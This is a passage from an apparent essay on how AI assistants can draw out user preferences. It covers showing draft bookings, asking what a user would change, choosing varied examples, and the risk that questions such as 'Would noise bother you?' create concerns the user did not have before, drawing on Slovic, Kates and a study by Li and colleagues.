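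A draft of the finished result can reveal more of what a user wants than a hypothetical case can. Suppose the dinner assistant shows the user a proposed booking, with the restaurant's photos and menu, before confirming it. A photo of a crowded bar may remind the user that they need quiet, even if the assistant has no feature for noise and chose the restaurant only for its price and location. The user will also object to a table on the terrace in January, which they would not have thought to rule out beforehand. The models in the planning tests described earlier also did much better once they could revise rejected plans.

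The assistant should ask what the user would change, not only whether they accept the draft. If the user just says no, an assistant that represents only cost and distance would have to attribute the objection to one or both of them. It would also help to show the user two or three places that differ in many ways. If the assistant picks examples by expected information gain, it will deliberately vary only cost and distance, and the places will differ in noise only by accident.

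Suggestions and examples can also create concerns. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, whatever the evidence says. They cite scientists working on recombinant DNA, who raised a remote risk of contamination and soon regretted the alarm that followed. A user who is asked "Would noise bother you?" might say yes without having cared before, much as people gave opinions about laws they had never heard of. Li and colleagues tested for such an effect by comparing the final judgments of people questioned by GPT-4 with those of people who wrote their own descriptions. They found none, but they compared the share of people who said yes to each case, in small groups, so they could have missed a modest shift. One way to limit the problem is to ask about a trade-off, such as whether the user would travel ten minutes further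 for a quieter room.

People can also imagine only so much from an example. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied residents of flood plains and found that they struggled to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred". The residents thought they needed to worry only about losses no larger than those from their most recent flood. Someone who has just started using a hearing aid may not yet know how hard it is to follow a conversation in a loud restaurant, and can't learn this from a photo of the restaurant taken on an empty afternoon.
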